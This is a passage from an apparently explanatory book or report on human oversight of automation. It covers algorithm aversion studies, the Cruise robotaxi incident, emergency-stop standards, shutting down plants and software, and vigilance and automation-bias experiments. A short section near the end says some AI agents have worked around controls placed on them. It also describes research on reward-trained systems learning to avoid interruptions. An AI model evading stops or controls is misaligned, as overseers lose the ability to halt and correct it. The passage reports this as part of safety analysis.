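In the last experiment in the table, the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. A margin of two percentiles persuaded almost as many people to use the machine's forecasts as a margin of ten. On average, people used less than the full margin, moving forecasts by five percentiles when allowed ten and by 1.3 when allowed two. People also want some control over forecasts made by humans. In a supplementary experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues mention in the accepted version, they preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

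The changes did not clearly make the forecasts more accurate. In another maths-test experiment, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, against 18.2 for those who used them unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who could change the forecasts without limit were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5.

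A limited override can still reduce the average error of a whole group, because more people use the model. As a rough illustration, take those error figures and combine them with the shares in the table. If 47 per cent of people accept a fixed model, the average error is

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5 percentiles.

If 71 per cent accept a model they can adjust by ten, it is

0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 ≈ 19.8 percentiles.

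Most of the gain comes from more people using the model, and very little from their adjustments. An employer who could impose the model would get an even lower average error, 18.2, if the staff tolerated it.

In the airline task, even the group's gain in accuracy disappeared with one kind of override. When people could change ten of the twenty forecasts as much as they liked, the share choosing the model rose from 47 to 77 per cent, but the group's forecasts were about as inaccurate as those of people who could change nothing. Some who accepted the model changed its forecasts so much that they became worse. Those who refused it also forecast unusually badly, perhaps because people who turned down even an adjustable model were more careless.

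The two-percentile margin does little damage, but it is nearly useless as a safeguard. In the invented pneumonia example, the model put an asthma patient's risk of death at 6 per cent when the risk at home was 25 per cent. A doctor allowed to move the figure by two points could have raised it only to 8 per cent. Dietvorst and colleagues recognise that people may need to make large changes when they have important information that an algorithm lacks, and they suggest allowing a limited number of these changes in fields where that happens. A very small override seems to be enough to make people comfortable, but the size they need depends on what the system might miss.

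### Does the power to adjust repair trust?

The maths-test experiment with the further comparison also tested how people reacted to learning how far off their forecasts had been. Its 818 participants first made ten forecasts using an assigned method. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could use them freely. They then learned their average error.

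Only the people who could not change the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, even though their forecasts were, if anything, more accurate. Having been able to adjust the model also made people more willing to use it unchanged. When everyone chose a method for the next round, 30 per cent of those people chose to do so, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to adjust it.

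In this experiment, the power to adjust prevented a loss of trust, which is easier than winning trust back. But that power may also have prevented some learning. If people's satisfaction hardly changes when they find out how far off they were, it will not be a useful sign that a system has begun to fail, for instance after a distribution shift. The result calls for some caution because the draft's abstract lists greater tolerance of errors among the findings, but the accepted version's abstract does not.

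Outside the laboratory, people may stop using their power to change the output. *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, describes schools that received a model as advice and could depart from it as much as they liked. Staff were sceptical at first, but over time they came to use the model almost unchanged. Massey and Simmons offer this approach as a way to get a good model accepted. But the same habit would also lead staff to accept a bad model, which is a concern for anyone who counts on them to catch its mistakes.

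*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found trust drops quickly after errors and often does not fully recover, even when the system's performance steadies. Good explanations may make up for part of the loss, according to the paper, but its own experiment gives a reason to be careful with that remedy. The researchers had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung cases with a conversational AI system. They varied the system's reliability and presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

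The format affected how much the doctors trusted the system but had no significant effect on how often they were right. Trust ratings were highest with highlighted text, although the researchers had predicted they would be lowest. A hospital could apparently raise its doctors' trust by changing the display without making their diagnoses more accurate. The doctors were right at least 95 per cent of the time on average, whether the system was more or less reliable, so a better format had little room to improve their accuracy. Even so, higher trust after a redesign is not evidence that the trust is better calibrated.

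### Some people prefer the algorithm

Some people start out favouring algorithms. In a series of experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

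These results are compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. For the most part, Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without first seeing the adviser fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happened after people had seen the errors. The task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes, which are matters of personal taste.

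People can also be reluctant to rely on a system before it has made any mistake. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 20 patients and 11 heart doctors about ARGUS, software that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Most were interested in such tools, and 12 patients and eight doctors thought it could help check or clarify a doctor's judgement. But many in both groups doubted that a low risk estimate would reassure patients, who might want a scan anyway, in which case even accurate software would not spare them one. The interviews, held in 2020 and 2021, covered what people expected of the software, so they cannot show how people would treat it after a missed diagnosis.

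Trust also does not always fall when it should. In a 2026 experiment with heart sounds, it fell far less than the machine's reliability did. A designer who has read only about algorithm aversion might therefore work only on raising trust among users who already trust the machine too much.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In laboratory experiments, people who misjudge a model lose a dollar or two. The stakes were higher for Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, whose driverless service in San Francisco ended because of a loss of trust.

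On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver would very probably have realised that she might be under the car and not moved it.

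Cruise met officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play all of it, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report that left out the dragging.

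The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the United States. It changed the software that had made the car pull over, and its chief executive resigned. During 2024 the company put cars back on the road in a few cities with people at the wheel. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

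Those are commercial reasons, and nobody can say whether Cruise would have survived if it had been frank from the start. But engineers could correct the car's response to a collision within weeks, while doubts about the company's honesty took much longer to remove. A regulator depends on the operator for most of what it knows, so a misleading account of one accident also casts doubt on the operator's reports of uneventful journeys. Perez (2026), writing mainly about AI agents in *The Law of Stop*, argues that supervising authorities need enforceable access to the evidence needed for a decision to stop. Such access would have let the department see the dragging without relying on Cruise's account.

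California withdrew its trust from only one operator. Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city and still had its permits when the December 2025 power cut stranded some of its taxis. California's response was closer to Lee and See's idea of specificity than a ban on all driverless cars would have been.

### When is it reasonable to lose trust?

Lost trust can be read as a useful signal that prompts people to take back control before the harm is repeated, or as a bias that makes them discard a better tool. The right reading depends on how much new information the error provides.

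A mistake is stronger evidence that a system is unreliable when it is the only output a user has checked than when the user has also seen many correct ones. Suppose a user thinks a system probably errs in 5 per cent of cases, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it errs in 20 per cent. If the first output the user checks is wrong, the probability of the higher error rate rises to about 31 per cent. If the user checks ten outputs and finds one mistake, the probability falls slightly, to about 9 per cent.

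By this standard, the evidence from the 2015 and 2018 experiments favours bias as the explanation for rejecting the model. The 2015 participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and most of those who could compare the model's forecasts with their own saw that it was more accurate. Its advantage was perhaps too small to notice in the business-school task without adding up the errors, but it was hard to miss in the airline task. The 2018 participants knew the model's average error before they chose, and more than half of those who could not change its forecasts still turned it down.

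California's officials were in a different position. The accident showed that the software could mistake a collision that left a person under the car for a minor one. This was a new kind of failure rather than one more error at a known rate. The officials could not weigh it against the record of safe journeys with much confidence, because that record came from the company that had left the dragging out of its account. Suspending the permits until they knew more was reasonable, even if Cruise's cars were on average safer than human drivers.

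Most overseers are better placed than either group, because they don't have to accept or reject a system as a whole. A radiologist who catches the software reporting a fracture in a nine-year-old's healthy wrist has learned something about how it reads children's growth plates, but very little about how it reads adults' scans. The radiologist can sensibly override it more readily for children and keep using it for everyone else. Dietvorst and colleagues' first participants could not be selective in this way, because they had to give up the model's good forecasts to avoid its bad ones.

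## How is a machine stopped safely?

A person overseeing a machine may have to stop it completely if they no longer trust it or see it hurting somebody. Engineers have worked on how to stop machines safely since the early railways, and providing a stop button has usually been easier than making sure the stopped machine is safe. It can still be hot, heavy or under pressure, and it may have stopped in a dangerous place.

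### What a red button has to do

Designers of industrial machinery have an international standard for emergency stops, known as ISO 13850. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) describes a function that a person sets off with a single action, and it lays down three main rules:

- The stop is available at all times, in every operating mode.
- It takes priority over the machine's other functions, but it must not interfere with protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.
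- The machine stays off until somebody deliberately resets the button. No start command works before then, and the reset only makes a restart possible.

The last rule protects people who cannot see each other. Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a long conveyor and a colleague presses the nearest stop button. If someone at the far end sees only that the belt has stopped and presses "start", the belt will not move. The STOP switch in the firefighters' lift follows much the same rule.

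ISO also requires that nobody should have to consider the effects of a stop before pressing the button, so the designers must consider them in advance. For example, a machine tool may hold a piece of metal in place with a magnet, and cutting the magnet's current could let the metal fly off. Such magnets and the brakes may have to keep working after the stop.

An emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only one section if stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards, provided that people at the button can tell which section it controls. Under ISO's rules, the emergency stop must add to guards and other safeguards, not replace them. ISO doesn't require one on machines where it wouldn't reduce the risk.

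### Three ways to cut the power

A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A lift whose brake clamps shut when the current fails |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it is standing | A large saw whose blade would otherwise spin on for a long time |
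| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on | A robot arm that holds a windscreen still while a worker checks it |

Category 0 sounds the safest, but a motor without power cannot help to slow the machine. Suppose a conveyor runs at 2 metres a second and takes six seconds to coast to a halt. If it slows steadily, it travels

½ × 2 × 6 = 6 metres

after somebody presses the button. If the motor brakes it in one second, it travels only one metre, which matters a great deal to the worker with the caught sleeve. The disadvantage of category 1 is that the motor and its controls must still be working. A category 0 stop needs little more than a switch that opens.

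Category 2 suits a routine pause, but it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the arm moving again while somebody is standing next to it. An emergency stop therefore has to be category 0 or 1.

### Stops that need no decision

A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while a person holds a control. If the user of a lawnmower lets go of the bar, the blade stops. Many trains have a pedal or handle that stops the train if the driver faints. The door button in the firefighters' lift is a similar control.

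The switch detects pressure but not attention. An unconscious driver's leg may keep a pedal down, and a bored operator can tape a handle in place. Some trains therefore also signal the driver every so often and brake if the driver doesn't respond.

An interlock blocks an operation unless some condition holds. Interlocks keep a microwave oven from heating with its door open and, through the landing-gear gauge, block a jet's reverse thrust in the air. Like the automatic cut-offs that halt trading on a stock exchange after a steep fall in prices, they work without anybody having to notice the danger.

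But an interlock, like the narrow systems it protects people from, is limited to the few inputs its designers chose. The microwave's interlock responds to an open door but not to a metal fork on the plate, so somebody in the kitchen still needs a way to turn the oven off.

### When "off" is safe, and nobody presses the button

Switching a machine off is safe only if it holds no dangerous energy, is somewhere it can stop without causing harm, and isn't doing work that people urgently need. A ventilator fails the third condition, and an aircraft in flight fails the first two. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

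An escalator is easy to stop safely because people can still use it as a staircase. Perez uses it as the simplest case in a comparison of how different industries stop dangerous machines. The hazard is visible, anybody present may press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe, although a sudden halt can throw riders off balance. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches, about a metre and a half.

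Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, in the Boston area. According to Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, his coat caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck as he tried to take it off. The escalator kept running. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Perez recounts that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21. McCluskey died ten days later.

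The video does not show why nobody pressed the stop button. Some passers-by were on the staircase alongside and may not have understood what they saw. Others may not have noticed the button or known that they were allowed to use it. Although anyone had permission to stop the machine, nobody at the station had the job of watching it.

The transit authority, the MBTA, afterwards told the public that anyone may press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator. *Escalator Safety* (2026), from fire officials in the neighbouring City of Cambridge, also advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach. In July the same escalator trapped another person's clothing. WHDH's *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026) reports that this time the rider ahead hit the button, and the victim had a hand injury. The MBTA's campaign may have helped, but one rescue is weak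 evidence of that, especially as the rescuer was only a few steps away.

A conspicuous stop button is also more likely to be misused. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. Not publicising the buttons had spared riders some falls, but it had also made rescue less likely in the rare case when a stop could save a life.

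### Shutting down a plant in the right order

Halting a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve may start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Suppose a reactor is cooled by water. If its operators turn off the pumps first, the reaction continues without cooling. They have to cut off the supply of chemicals, let the reaction die down while the water still flows, and only then stop the pumps.

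Engineers work out this order beforehand and build several layers of protection around it. Perez lists the operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. In the automatic layer, sensors measure quantities such as pressure, and a controller moves the valves to a safe position when a reading crosses a set limit. The equipment commonly needs power or a signal to stay in its running position, so a broken wire also moves the plant towards its safe state. A dead man's switch works on the same principle, but relies on a person's hand instead of an electric current.

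Layers of protection help because only one of them has to work, whereas the argument for a final human control requires all of its premises to be true. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and do so independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a single cause can disable several layers.

In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a fail-safe shutdown. A more careful attacker might have left the plant running with no automatic shutdown.

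An alarm also protects nobody if operators misread it. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem, liquid that was mostly water collecting in the pipes. This time the liquid was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### How switching off an engine released a train

The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec, began with a train that was already standing still. Perez summarises the findings of Canada's Transportation Safety Board:

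1. On the evening of 5 July 2013, the engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, just over seven miles above the town.
2. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves. Air brakes supplied the rest of the force, and they needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure.
3. Later that night a fire broke out in the lead locomotive.
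4. Firefighters shut off its fuel and turned off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. No locomotive was now running.
5. Air leaked from the brakes, and nothing replaced it. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll.
6. At about 1.15 a.m. it derailed in the centre of the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Let *H* be the holding force of the hand brakes, *A* that of the air brakes, and *G* the pull of gravity down the slope. The train stood still as long as

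*H* + *A* ≥ *G*.

Because *H* was smaller than *G*, the train was safe only while *A* made up the difference. Switching off the engine removed the supply, and *A* gradually shrank until the train moved. A sudden release of the brakes would have been easier to notice.

The firefighters followed a procedure for dealing with a burning engine, and shutting the engine off was right for that purpose but wrong for the train behind it. The shutdown would have been harmless if the hand brakes had been strong enough to hold the train on their own, so officials focused on how railways secure a train after it stops. Canada's transport department ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives from intruders and to remove the handle that sets their direction. It also forbade them to leave unattended on a main track any locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

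### One stopped train endangers the next

Even a well-secured train can be a hazard, because another train may be coming up behind it. Railway signals normally allow only one train at a time onto each stretch of track. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London also had a procedure for trains that stopped on the open line. The guard at the rear had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail at set distances. When an approaching train set one off, its driver had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If no further signal came, he had to treat that as a sign of danger.

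At three miles an hour, the guard needed a quarter of an hour to walk that distance, and the following train might arrive first. As trains became faster and needed more room to brake, the guard had to walk farther. Railways therefore adopted radio, lineside telephones and a wire that crews clip across the two rails. The wire makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train change to danger automatically.

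Designers of a passenger alarm also have to consider the rest of the railway. On current trains in Britain, pulling the alarm while the train stands at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Passengers still do not need to weigh the consequences before they pull the handle, because the driver makes that judgement.

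Passengers who pull an alarm need to know that somebody has received it. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers.

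False alarms also cause more disruption on a railway than on an escalator. The British operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each.

### A driverless car has to find somewhere to stand

A car that loses power on a motorway rolls to a halt in a lane of fast traffic. Engineers therefore design driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. Getting there may take a minute of steering, braking and watching the traffic. The equipment needed for this may be what failed, so the car needs backup brakes, steering and computers.

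No single rule for where to stop fits every case. The Cruise taxi did harm by pulling over after it had stopped, when staying put would have been safer. Some of Waymo's taxis added to a jam by standing still, and they would have done better to clear the road, provided that nobody was in the way.

A stop button for passengers in a self-driving car should probably work like the alarm on a train between stations, making the car find a safe place to stop and confirming that it is doing so. A button that cut the power would be simpler and more reliable, but on a motorway it could kill the person who pressed it.

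### Would a pause be better than a stop?

People may not press a stop button because of the trouble of restarting the system. For this reason, Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes an "intervention" control that briefly suspends or changes what the automation is doing. The automation then resumes, and the system stays active in the background throughout.

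One example is the assistant that brakes a truck to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake even though the driver sees no need. Some drivers switch it off in such places and occasionally forget to switch it back on, which leaves them unprotected later. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and then signal that it was active again.

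A simple calculation shows why the cost of a restart could matter. If *p* is the probability that a machine is about to cause an accident, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of halting it, a stop is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If an accident would cost £50,000, a stop that costs £1,000 in lost work pays only when the probability of the accident is above 2 per cent. A pause that costs £50 pays at anything above 0.1 per cent, so the operator can act on a much weaker suspicion.

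Herrmann asserts that people avoid emergency stops because of the cost but does not test this. Perez cites a figure from aviation that is consistent with the claim. Pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, although the rules require them to go around and try again, which takes time and fuel. But they may also continue because they expect to correct the approach. The passers-by at Davis station had almost nothing to lose by pressing the button, and they still did not press it. A cheaper stop may therefore help an operator who is reluctant to interrupt production, but not a bystander who does not realise that the decision is theirs.

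The proposal also conflicts with ISO's rule that a machine must stay off until somebody resets it. That rule suits the conveyor, which is safe when off and could injure the worker whose sleeve is still caught if it restarted automatically. A timer is suitable only for systems like the brake assistant, which is usually safer on, because the danger is that the driver will forget to restore it. Herrmann also imagines a driver who pauses an automatic parking system while a group of small children goes by. If that pause ended after thirty seconds, the car might move while one child was still behind it, so the driver should decide when it resumes.

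Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. A simple pause is at the lowest level. Higher levels include taking over the controls, changing a threshold for one case, and coordinating several automated processes whose effects interact. The order comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and nobody has yet tested it on these controls.

Frequent interventions at any level are useful information. If drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, it is better to change how the assistant behaves there. Herrmann suggests suppressing the assistant temporarily while giving a clear warning in the cab. The system has to record each intervention and its location so that such patterns can be found. People should approve the permanent change.

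### Stopping software

A program has no momentum, but it may be running in many places and may already have sent instructions to other programs. If hospital software that looks for fractures begins to report them in healthy children, the hospital has several options short of removing the software.

**Revoking permissions** takes away the program's ability to act. Software uses accounts and digital keys to reach other systems, so the hospital can withdraw the key that lets the program write in patients' records. The program may continue to analyse scans, but it can't enter its findings in the records. Perez points out that such measures work whatever the program produces.

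**Disabling one feature** is more selective. The hospital can turn off the analysis of children's scans and keep it for adults, much as Uber could have switched off surge pricing without stopping the cars. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, but all of them stayed on the road because the recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions. A selective stop preserves what works, but only if the fault is in the part that people switch off.

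**Returning to an earlier version**, which programmers call a rollback, works well when an update caused the problem, but it doesn't fix a distribution shift. If the hospital has just opened a children's ward, last month's version may make the same mistake, and a version from three years ago may do worse.

**Checking every copy** matters because a stop command may not reach all of them. Suppose the software runs on 200 workstations and the command succeeds on each with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds on all of them is

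0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one copy is still running. The hospital needs a list of the copies and confirmation from each that it has stopped. Another method works like a dead man's switch, with each copy needing fresh permission every few minutes and halting if none arrives. A copy that loses contact with the hospital's network then stops by itself, though a network fault would also stop copies that were working well.

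Work in progress is another problem. Perez notes that a halted AI system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent. In the hospital, false fracture reports may be queued for doctors to read, and other scans may be queued for an analysis that the program will never complete. The staff should hold back the suspect reports and pass the unread scans to radiologists before they shut the program down. Like the operators of a chemical plant, they need to know the right order beforehand. They also need enough people who can still read the scans unaided.

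### A machine that does not resist

All these methods assume that the machine is passive, meaning that it may be hard to stop but does nothing to prevent people from stopping it. Perez observes that a train resists only through its momentum, and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. Fracture software is also passive. It receives scans and returns findings, which give it no information about its off switch and no way to affect it. The assumption has not always held for agents built on general-purpose models, some of which have worked around controls that people placed on them.

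Interruptions can slightly change what some narrow systems do if they learn from experience. Perez cites 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that a system trained by rewards may learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers. If staff often halt it in one busy aisle, it may learn to take a longer route because halts there reduce its deliveries, even though it has no concept of a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong found that designers can make some, but not all, learning methods safe to interrupt. A simpler precaution, where the task allows it, is to finish training the system before it starts work, so that it doesn't learn from later halts.

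## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

An override or a stop button is useful only if somebody realises when to use it. The second premise of the argument for a final human control is that a person can see the error. Researchers can test this premise by planting mistakes in a machine's output and counting how many of them people catch. In such experiments people have caught some of the mistakes, but when the machine was wrong they have often done worse than people who had no machine.

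Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss a machine's mistakes. Attention fades when mistakes are rare. Automation bias can keep people from checking at all. Seeing the machine's answer first also pulls their own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply during the first half hour and more slowly after that.

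*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline in vigilance. These results suggest that employers won't prevent the decline by telling overseers to concentrate harder.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which assumes that every glance produces an impression of some strength. Impressions are stronger on average when a signal is present, but they overlap with those produced when there is none, so the observer reports a signal only when the impression exceeds a cut-off. The observer's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. Suppose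 *d′* is initially 2 and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. The share of signals that the observer reports can then fall from 84 to 50 per cent either because *d′* falls to 1 while the cut-off stays the same distance above the no-signal average, or because the cut-off rises by one standard deviation while *d′* stays at 2.

| Observer | *d′* | Cut-off, above the average without a signal | Signals reported | False alarms |
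|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if more cautious | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Later, if less sensitive | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Early experiments conflicted on why observers detect less over time. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious, while another team concluded that they became less sensitive. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which caution and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, but sensitivity did not. If that is right, some overseers who miss an error have noticed something odd and let it pass.

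Letting a possible error pass can even be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a scan looks odd in a way that is ten times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right. If the software errs in half of all cases, there is a 91 per cent chance that it is wrong about this scan. If it errs in one case in a hundred, the chance is only 9 per cent. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The researchers varied the share of rows that contained one from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger disks were more common, people found a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms, while their sensitivity stayed about the same over the session.

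An overseer may therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation". An employer could try planting known errors among the outputs and telling overseers afterwards which ones they missed. This would make errors more common and give overseers the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers, but they would probably also reject more good outputs.

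### An answer that is already on the screen

Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief movement, which is like the task of a person on the loop who watches a machine run. A doctor in the loop can usually look at a scan for longer, but the software may have given its answer before the doctor begins, which creates other problems.

Automation bias is a familiar reason people miss a machine's mistakes. The Straits Times opinion column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. These people had good evidence in front of them but relied on the machine's output instead.

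Anchoring can affect even people who check the machine's answer. A doctor who has read the word "abnormal" may listen carefully to a patient's heart, but will be listening for a murmur and may mistake an ambiguous sound for one. A natural remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given their own. This should also reduce automation bias, because people cannot accept an answer they have not seen.

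### Heart sounds from a failing machine

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on a machine that gradually failed, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who work under senior doctors' supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

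Each participant judged 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had classified 96 per cent of recordings correctly when its developers validated it. But the researchers had edited its recommendations to make it less reliable with each block of ten recordings. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal.

| Block | Recommendations that were right | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
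|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

The participants also saw pictures of each sound. In the last block, these pictures came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups of 24. One group saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The other group listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers.

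Across both groups, participants' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have gone along with the machine about four times in ten.

Tiredness does not seem to explain the fall. The second group's unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards they were better than the final answers. The mismatched pictures are not a sufficient explanation either, because this group saw the same pictures when they gave their unaided answers, and only the advice was different.

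After the experiment, only six participants (12.5 per cent) said without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed the decline. Average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although its reliability had dropped from 90 per cent to zero.

Participants who answered before seeing the system's answer also became less sure of their own answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system questioned their own judgement instead of the machine. If so, the system's errors made people less inclined to override it just when they needed to do so more often.

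The experiment has important limits. Everyone met the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. The system collapsed within 40 recordings, while a hospital's software might fail more slowly or only occasionally. Participants worked in a laboratory on one small part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and no other measurements to consult. Such information might help a doctor spot a bad recommendation, but a busy clinic would also bring interruptions and time pressure. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though more experienced participants did not do detectably better.

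### Doctors who saw the results

The participants in the heart-sound experiment did not find out which of their answers were right, so they could check the machine only against what they heard themselves. A doctor who also sees what happens to patients might notice an error more easily.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a chance to notice whether an AI system was wrong. In their first experiment, they analysed the results of 105 participants recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease, for which a drug was still in development. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

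The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

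The second rating was almost exactly right, so the false label made physicians overrate the drug in the first group more than it made them underrate it in the second. Even so, each physician left an average of about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, and the drug would have cured about five of those ten.

By acting on the labels, the physicians also produced results that seemed to confirm them. With these rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A physician who counted only recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right. To find the mistake, the physician had to look only at the treated patients, who recovered equally often under either label. Similarly, in the pneumonia data, the intensive care that doctors gave asthma patients had made asthma look protective.

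In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they received it or not, so the number of recoveries no longer differed between the groups. The physicians missed both the false labels and the drug's ineffectiveness. They still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the true value was 0.

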